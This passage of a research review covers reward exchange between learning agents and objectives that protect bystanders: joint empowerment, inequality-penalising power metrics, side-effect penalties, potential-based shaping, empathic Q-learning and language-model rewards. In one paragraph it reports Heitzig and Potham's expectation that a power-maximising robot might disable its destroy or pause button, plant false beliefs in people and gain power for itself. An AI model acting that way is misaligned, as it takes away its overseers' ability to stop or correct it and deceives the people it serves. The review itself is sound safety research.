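Designers can also let agents change one another's rewards directly. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists gifts and exchanges of reward among the ways to do this. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues gave each agent a function that sets how much reward to send to each other agent, based on that agent's actions. The recipient adds these rewards to its task reward and learns from the total. The sender then observes how the recipient's behaviour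 has changed and adjusts the rewards it sends to increase its own task reward.

The method can solve problems that ordinary learners can't. In one game, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if another agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever. Ordinary learners never managed this. Pairs that could reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9.

Yang, Li and colleagues warn that it is still an open question how to stop an agent from exploiting others through the rewards it gives them. One of their experiments comes close to showing this. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and its partner gets 0. When both agents could give rewards, they learned to cooperate. When only one could, it learned to defect while rewarding the other for cooperating, and their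 combined score was about −3.

For example, a payment of 1.5 is enough to change the recipient's behaviour:

| Recipient's choice when the payer defects | Recipient's game score | Payment | Total it learns from | Payer's game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Cooperates | −3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

If the reward had been taken from the giver's own score, this would be a trade. The giver would end up with 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, the same as the recipient, and both would be better off than if they had both defected. But in this experiment the reward wasn't taken from anyone. The giver kept its score of 0, while the recipient got the worst score in the game and a training signal. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* raises a related objection, that built-in social rewards often come with no explanation of where the extra reward comes from.

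The same doubt applies to the method's success in *Cleanup*, where two agents together collected far more apples than ordinary learners did. One cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and sent reward to the cleaner. Each point it sent lowered its own objective by only 0.0001 points. Whether the cleaner was well rewarded or exploited depends on whether the reward it received was worth anything to it outside training.

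Agents in these experiments couldn't refuse rewards from other agents, though Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some of them. These rewards could range from zero to a fixed maximum, so no agent could use them to penalize or threaten another.

The payer can be exploited as well. The researchers periodically tested the apple-eating agent with scripted partners. For much of training, it paid considerably more to a partner that cleaned the river than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also paid for misses, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. A partner that learned this could have collected payments for pretending to clean.

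## What has been tried to prevent these harms, and what does it cost?

The most direct remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. In simulation, this removed most of the harm to bystanders, but users earned less reward. Other remedies penalise inequality or side effects, stop an intrinsic reward from changing the task, or give the agent an estimate of what others want. Most tests of these remedies had only one learning agent, so they provide little evidence about environments where several agents learn.

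### Adding the bystander to the objective

A joint empowerment objective adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's:

J = J_U + λ · J_B

If the designer sets the weight λ to zero, the assistant serves only the user. Yang and colleagues tested λ = 1 in the 106 variants of their hallway layout where this assistant had disempowered the bystander. They had expected that simply adding the two terms would not fully solve the problem.

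They report a better result than they expected. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander earned more reward than with the user-only assistant, and the user earned less (p < 0.001 for both).

An appendix to the first version of the paper gives the reverse of the percentages in the main text. In the appendix, the bystander gained empowerment in 51 layouts (48%) and still lost some while the user gained in 55 (52%). Where the bystander gained, their final empowerment was on average 2.08% higher than with a randomly acting assistant, and in the other layouts it was 0.59% lower. The second difference was not statistically significant, but the average could hide clear losses in a few layouts. Whichever percentages are right, joint empowerment left the bystander about as well off on average as a random assistant would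 have.

Some of the user's loss may come from what the assistant happened to learn rather than from a real conflict between the two people, because the assistant could have helped the user in the original hallway without blocking anyone. Yang and colleagues did not separate these causes. They add that an assistant that helps its user less in order to protect others may be better aligned with society's values, depending on whose interests it should serve.

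### Choosing weights and knowing what people can do

Yang and colleagues tried only equal weights, but the choice of weights can change what the assistant does. In the earlier case, pushing a box left raises the user's empowerment from 0 to 2.32 bits and lowers a bystander's from 2 bits to 1. When the assistant has no other way to free the user, it pushes the box if λ is below 2.32.

Suppose three bystanders would each lose one bit if the assistant pushed the box. With λ = 1, the assistant compares a total of 6 bits for doing nothing with 5.32 bits for pushing, so it does nothing and leaves the user with no options. A smaller λ would free the user here, but in other cases it would let the assistant take a lot from a bystander for a modest gain to the user.

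The assistant also needs an accurate model of what each bystander can do. Suppose it models everyone as able to climb a step, and parks a trolley on the ramp beside the step. It would calculate that nobody has lost anything, but a person in a wheelchair could no longer get in. Yang and colleagues warn that joint empowerment would be difficult with several bystanders because it assumes the assistant knows each person's possible actions, which may be unrealistic.

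### Penalising inequality

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an objective that covers any number of people and gives extra protection to those with the fewest options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised that objective and derived its form from a list of requirements.

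They measure a person's power by the goals that person could reach, where a goal is any set of states the person might want. In the revised version, the power of person h is

I_h = log₂ Σ C_h(g)^ζ, summing over all possible goals g

C_h(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g, discounted for delay. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment in a world without randomness.

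Setting the exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If the choice is between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, the agent can reach each outcome with a probability of at most ½, so the choice is worth log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

The next step combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h), summing over all people h

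With ξ = 1, someone with no options adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ½, and someone with 2 bits adds ¼. The robot tries to keep this sum low. Giving more options to someone who already has many hardly reduces it, as the table shows for two people.

| Power of the two people | Added together | Sum the robot keeps low (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.50 |
| 1 bit and 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.63 |
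| 0 bits and 4 bits | 4 bits | 1.06 |
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 0 bits and 10 bits | 10 bits | 1.001 |

A robot with this objective ranks the fourth row above the fifth, because no gain for the second person makes up for the first person losing their last choice between two options.

The formula must count everyone equally, people whose power stays the same must not affect a comparison, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must improve the result. The ranking must also stay the same if a delay reduces everyone's chances by the same factor. The formula meets this last requirement because such a delay takes the same number of bits from each person, which multiplies every term in the sum by the same number. Heitzig and Potham prove that no other form for the terms meets these and a few similar requirements.

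The protection weakens as more people stand to gain. The 2026 paper shows that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can outweigh one person's loss of that bit, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 1, this guarantee holds only when one other person gains. If two others each rise from 1 bit to 3 while a third person drops to zero, the sum the robot minimizes falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the robot would take the third person's last choice. Extending the guarantee to gains by a thousand others would require ξ to be about 10, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful.

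In the example with the boxed-in user and three bystanders, ξ = 1 is just enough for the robot to push the box, because pushing it lowers the sum from 1.75 to 1.70. If a fourth bystander also lost one bit, pushing the box would raise the sum from 2 to 2.2, and the robot would leave the user trapped. With ξ = 2, it would free the user in both cases. The formula uses one number, ξ, for everybody instead of a weight for each person, but someone still has to choose that number.

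The full objective also covers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−η·Pₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is the combined power at time t, γ makes later times count for less, and E is an average over possible futures. A larger η makes the robot less willing to let people have little power now in return for more later, and a larger ρ makes it avoid uncertain outcomes.

The robot chooses its actions at random, but favours those with better scores. In the 2025 experiment, it would choose an action 32 times as often as another with twice the expected long-run penalty. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always choosing the best-scoring action because their formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised its score could seriously damage whatever the formula left out.

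### What the tests cover, and the costs they leave

The 2025 paper includes one simulation, in which a locked door separates a person from a goal the robot doesn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The simulation included only one person, so it did not test the protection against inequality. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves the tests to a companion paper.

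Heitzig and Potham analysed some situations with several people. A robot dividing resources between two people will usually divide them equally, but it may give everything to one person if power grows steeply enough with resources. Suppose a full unit of resources gives someone 1 bit of power and half a unit gives only 0.25 bits. With ξ = 1, an equal division gives a sum of 1.68 and giving the whole unit to one person gives 1.5. The robot prefers the lower sum, so it would choose the unequal division.

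Heitzig and Potham also expect some behaviour that many people would object to. A robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might even disable a pause button if people depended heavily on the robot. It could also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, since they occur only when they raise human power as the formula measures it.

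The objective also requires the robot to predict how each person would act for every goal they might have, so the robot needs to know at least as much about bystanders as it would with joint empowerment. Heitzig and Potham warn that a flawed model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot overestimates what people can do. They have not yet studied how people's power over one another affects the results.

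### Penalising side effects

A designer can also leave the agent's main objective unchanged and subtract a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed one such penalty, called relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline → x) − R(current → x), 0)

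R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. For example, suppose a robot can be in any of four places in a room and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can never again reach the four states in which the vase is whole. If delays don't count, the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalises an agent for actions that change its ability to achieve a set of extra goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need. This makes it relevant to self-empowering agents such as those in Crafter.

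Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the agent itself can still do, not what people can do. The methods can therefore miss harm to a bystander. For example, suppose a robot and a bystander each have a remote control for a gate, and while tidying up, the robot puts the bystander's remote on a shelf that only the robot can reach.

| | Bystander has a remote | Remote is on the shelf |
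|---|---|---|
| Gate positions that remain reachable | Open and closed | Open and closed |
| Robot's ability to open or close the gate | Full | Full |
| Bystander's empowerment over the gate, if the robot leaves it alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The robot could take the remote down again, so every state remains reachable and relative reachability gives no penalty, or only a small one for the time needed to fetch the remote if delays count. Attainable utility preservation also gives no penalty if its extra goals concern only the position of the gate. But the bystander can no longer decide whether the gate opens. Both methods could similarly fail to penalize freezing a bystander for four time steps, because every state is reachable again once the freeze ends.

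A designer could calculate which states the bystander can reach through its own actions. This would detect the loss, but it would again require a model of what each bystander can do.

Side-effect penalties are most useful against permanent damage, such as when an assistant pushes a box into a corner and cannot pull it out. Their original tests used small grid worlds with one learning agent, so they don't show how well the penalties protect a bystander with their own goals. Yang and colleagues mention a related method based on the reward a future agent could still earn in the same environment, but note that its agents do not interact directly.

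Yang and colleagues also worry that restricting an assistant may prevent side effects only by making it less helpful. In their experiment described earlier, limiting the assistant to pushing did not prevent the harm. That assistant had weaker abilities but no penalty, so the result doesn't directly test either method.

### Keeping an intrinsic reward from changing the task

Potential-based shaping addresses a different failure, in which the intrinsic reward draws an agent away from its task. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change when it moves from s to s':

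F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

An agent cannot gain from this reward by going round in circles. If Φ is 0 in the hall and 2 in the kitchen, and γ = 0.9, walking to the kitchen gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Walking back gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds up to 0.

Over a whole episode, nearly all the terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

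The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This assumes that the potential counts as zero once the episode ends, or that the episode continues indefinitely with bounded potentials.

The same argument works for a game. Whatever the other players do, shaping changes a player's expected total reward by the same amount for each of its own strategies. The player's best replies therefore stay the same, and so do the game's Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the learners reach, because it changes the rewards they receive along the way.

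Empowerment fits this form because a designer can use a state's empowerment as its potential. The agent then gains reward when its options increase and loses reward when they decrease. In the earlier example of food in a corridor, the agent stayed away because a rival's presence meant that entering would lower the agent's empowerment by 1.32 points. With shaping and no discounting, the agent would regain those 1.32 points on returning to the junction, so it would go in and take the food.

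Curiosity rewards are harder to handle because they depend on what the agent has already seen and learned, not just on the current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to more rewards, including complex learned ones. Its method converts an intrinsic reward into a potential-based form and provably preserves the set of optimal policies.

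For example, a training method can give an agent a curiosity bonus throughout an episode, then subtract the whole amount at the end, adjusted for discounting. The bonus can still guide the agent during training, but every policy ends up with the same total bonus. The guard robot watching an accomplice's gestures would lose the bonus it got for watching but keep the point for catching the intruder.

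Forbes and colleagues tested their method in two small environments, one where an agent has to find a key to a door and one where it walks along a cliff. The method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) added a more general method that covers every potential-based shaping function. Both test environments have only one agent, so the results don't show how the method performs when other agents are learning too.

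Shaping does not help when the intrinsic reward is the whole objective. If an assistant's only reward is the user's empowerment, converting it to a shaping reward makes the assistant's expected total −Φ(s₀) whatever it does. Freeing the user, ignoring them and blocking a bystander would all score the same, so the assistant would have no incentive to help or to harm.

Shaping also preserves any harm that the task itself rewards. If agents do best individually by taking apples until none grow back, they will still do so at equilibrium after shaping. Intrinsic rewards based on guilt or social influence could make such groups more cooperative because they change the agents' objectives. Designers can use shaping to keep a curious agent focused on its task, but they have to change what agents are rewarded for to make them treat each other better.

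### Imagining the other agent's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that takes others' interests into account without being told what they are. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The empathic version has four steps:

1. The agent learns the value of actions to itself in the usual way.
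2. After each action, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places.
3. The agent's own network estimates how good it would be to be in the neighbour's position.
4. A second network learns a weighted average of the two values, and the agent chooses its actions by that average.

The weighted average is

value = β · (value to the agent itself) + (1 − β) · (value of being in the neighbour's place)

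Here β sets how selfish the agent is, and at β = 1 the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. For example, suppose hitting a neighbour is worth 10 to the agent and puts the neighbour in a position worth 0, while avoiding the neighbour gives both a value of 8. A completely selfish agent hits its neighbour. With β = 0.5, hitting scores 5 and avoiding scores 8, so the agent avoids the neighbour. The agent prefers hitting only when β is above 0.8.

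In the main experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for each step it kept operating, up to 500. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, and a harmed cat left the grid.

Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time during much of training. The cat was the only danger in the environment, so a selfish robot could make itself safe by getting rid of the cat. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it. Bussmann and colleagues also reduced harm by giving an ordinary robot a hard-coded penalty of 100 points for harming the cat. Empathy is therefore most useful against harms that the designer did not think to penalise.

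The results are averages over five training runs. The program always had the cat's location, even when the robot couldn't see it, and the researchers wrote the code that swapped their positions. A real robot would lack this help. The method also assumes that the neighbour values what the robot values. This is reasonable for a collision that would damage either of them. But the method wouldn't discourage a waterproof robot from soaking a person, or a robot that never needed sleep from vacuuming at night, because neither robot would be penalised if the same thing happened to it. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would have to learn which of its rewards apply to which neighbours.

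Bussmann and colleagues report that empathy also reduced side effects in a second environment, where the robot collected batteries that a human could also use and each additional battery was worth less to the robot. In both environments, only the robot learned. A neighbour that also learned might exploit the robot, for instance by standing wherever the robot would least like to be until the robot gave something up. The guilty agents described earlier have a similar weakness.

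### Borrowing judgements from a language model

An agent can learn from a source that already contains many human judgements, instead of projecting its own rewards onto others. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of short text messages from *NetHack*, a dungeon game, and trained an intrinsic reward on its preferences. Players in *NetHack* start with a pet, and agents with this reward killed their pets less often. This is plausibly because the language model had picked up the common view that killing one's pet is bad, so nobody had to write a rule about pets.

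This kind of reward could address widely recognised harms that appear in the text the model reads. It might miss the harm from the tidied-away remote control, because a message that the robot has put something on a shelf wouldn't show that someone else needed it. *Motif* had one learning agent, and the game's rules controlled the pets, so it shows that a learned reward can make an agent gentler towards a scripted companion. It doesn't test whether the reward would protect a person or another learner whose interests conflict with the agent's.
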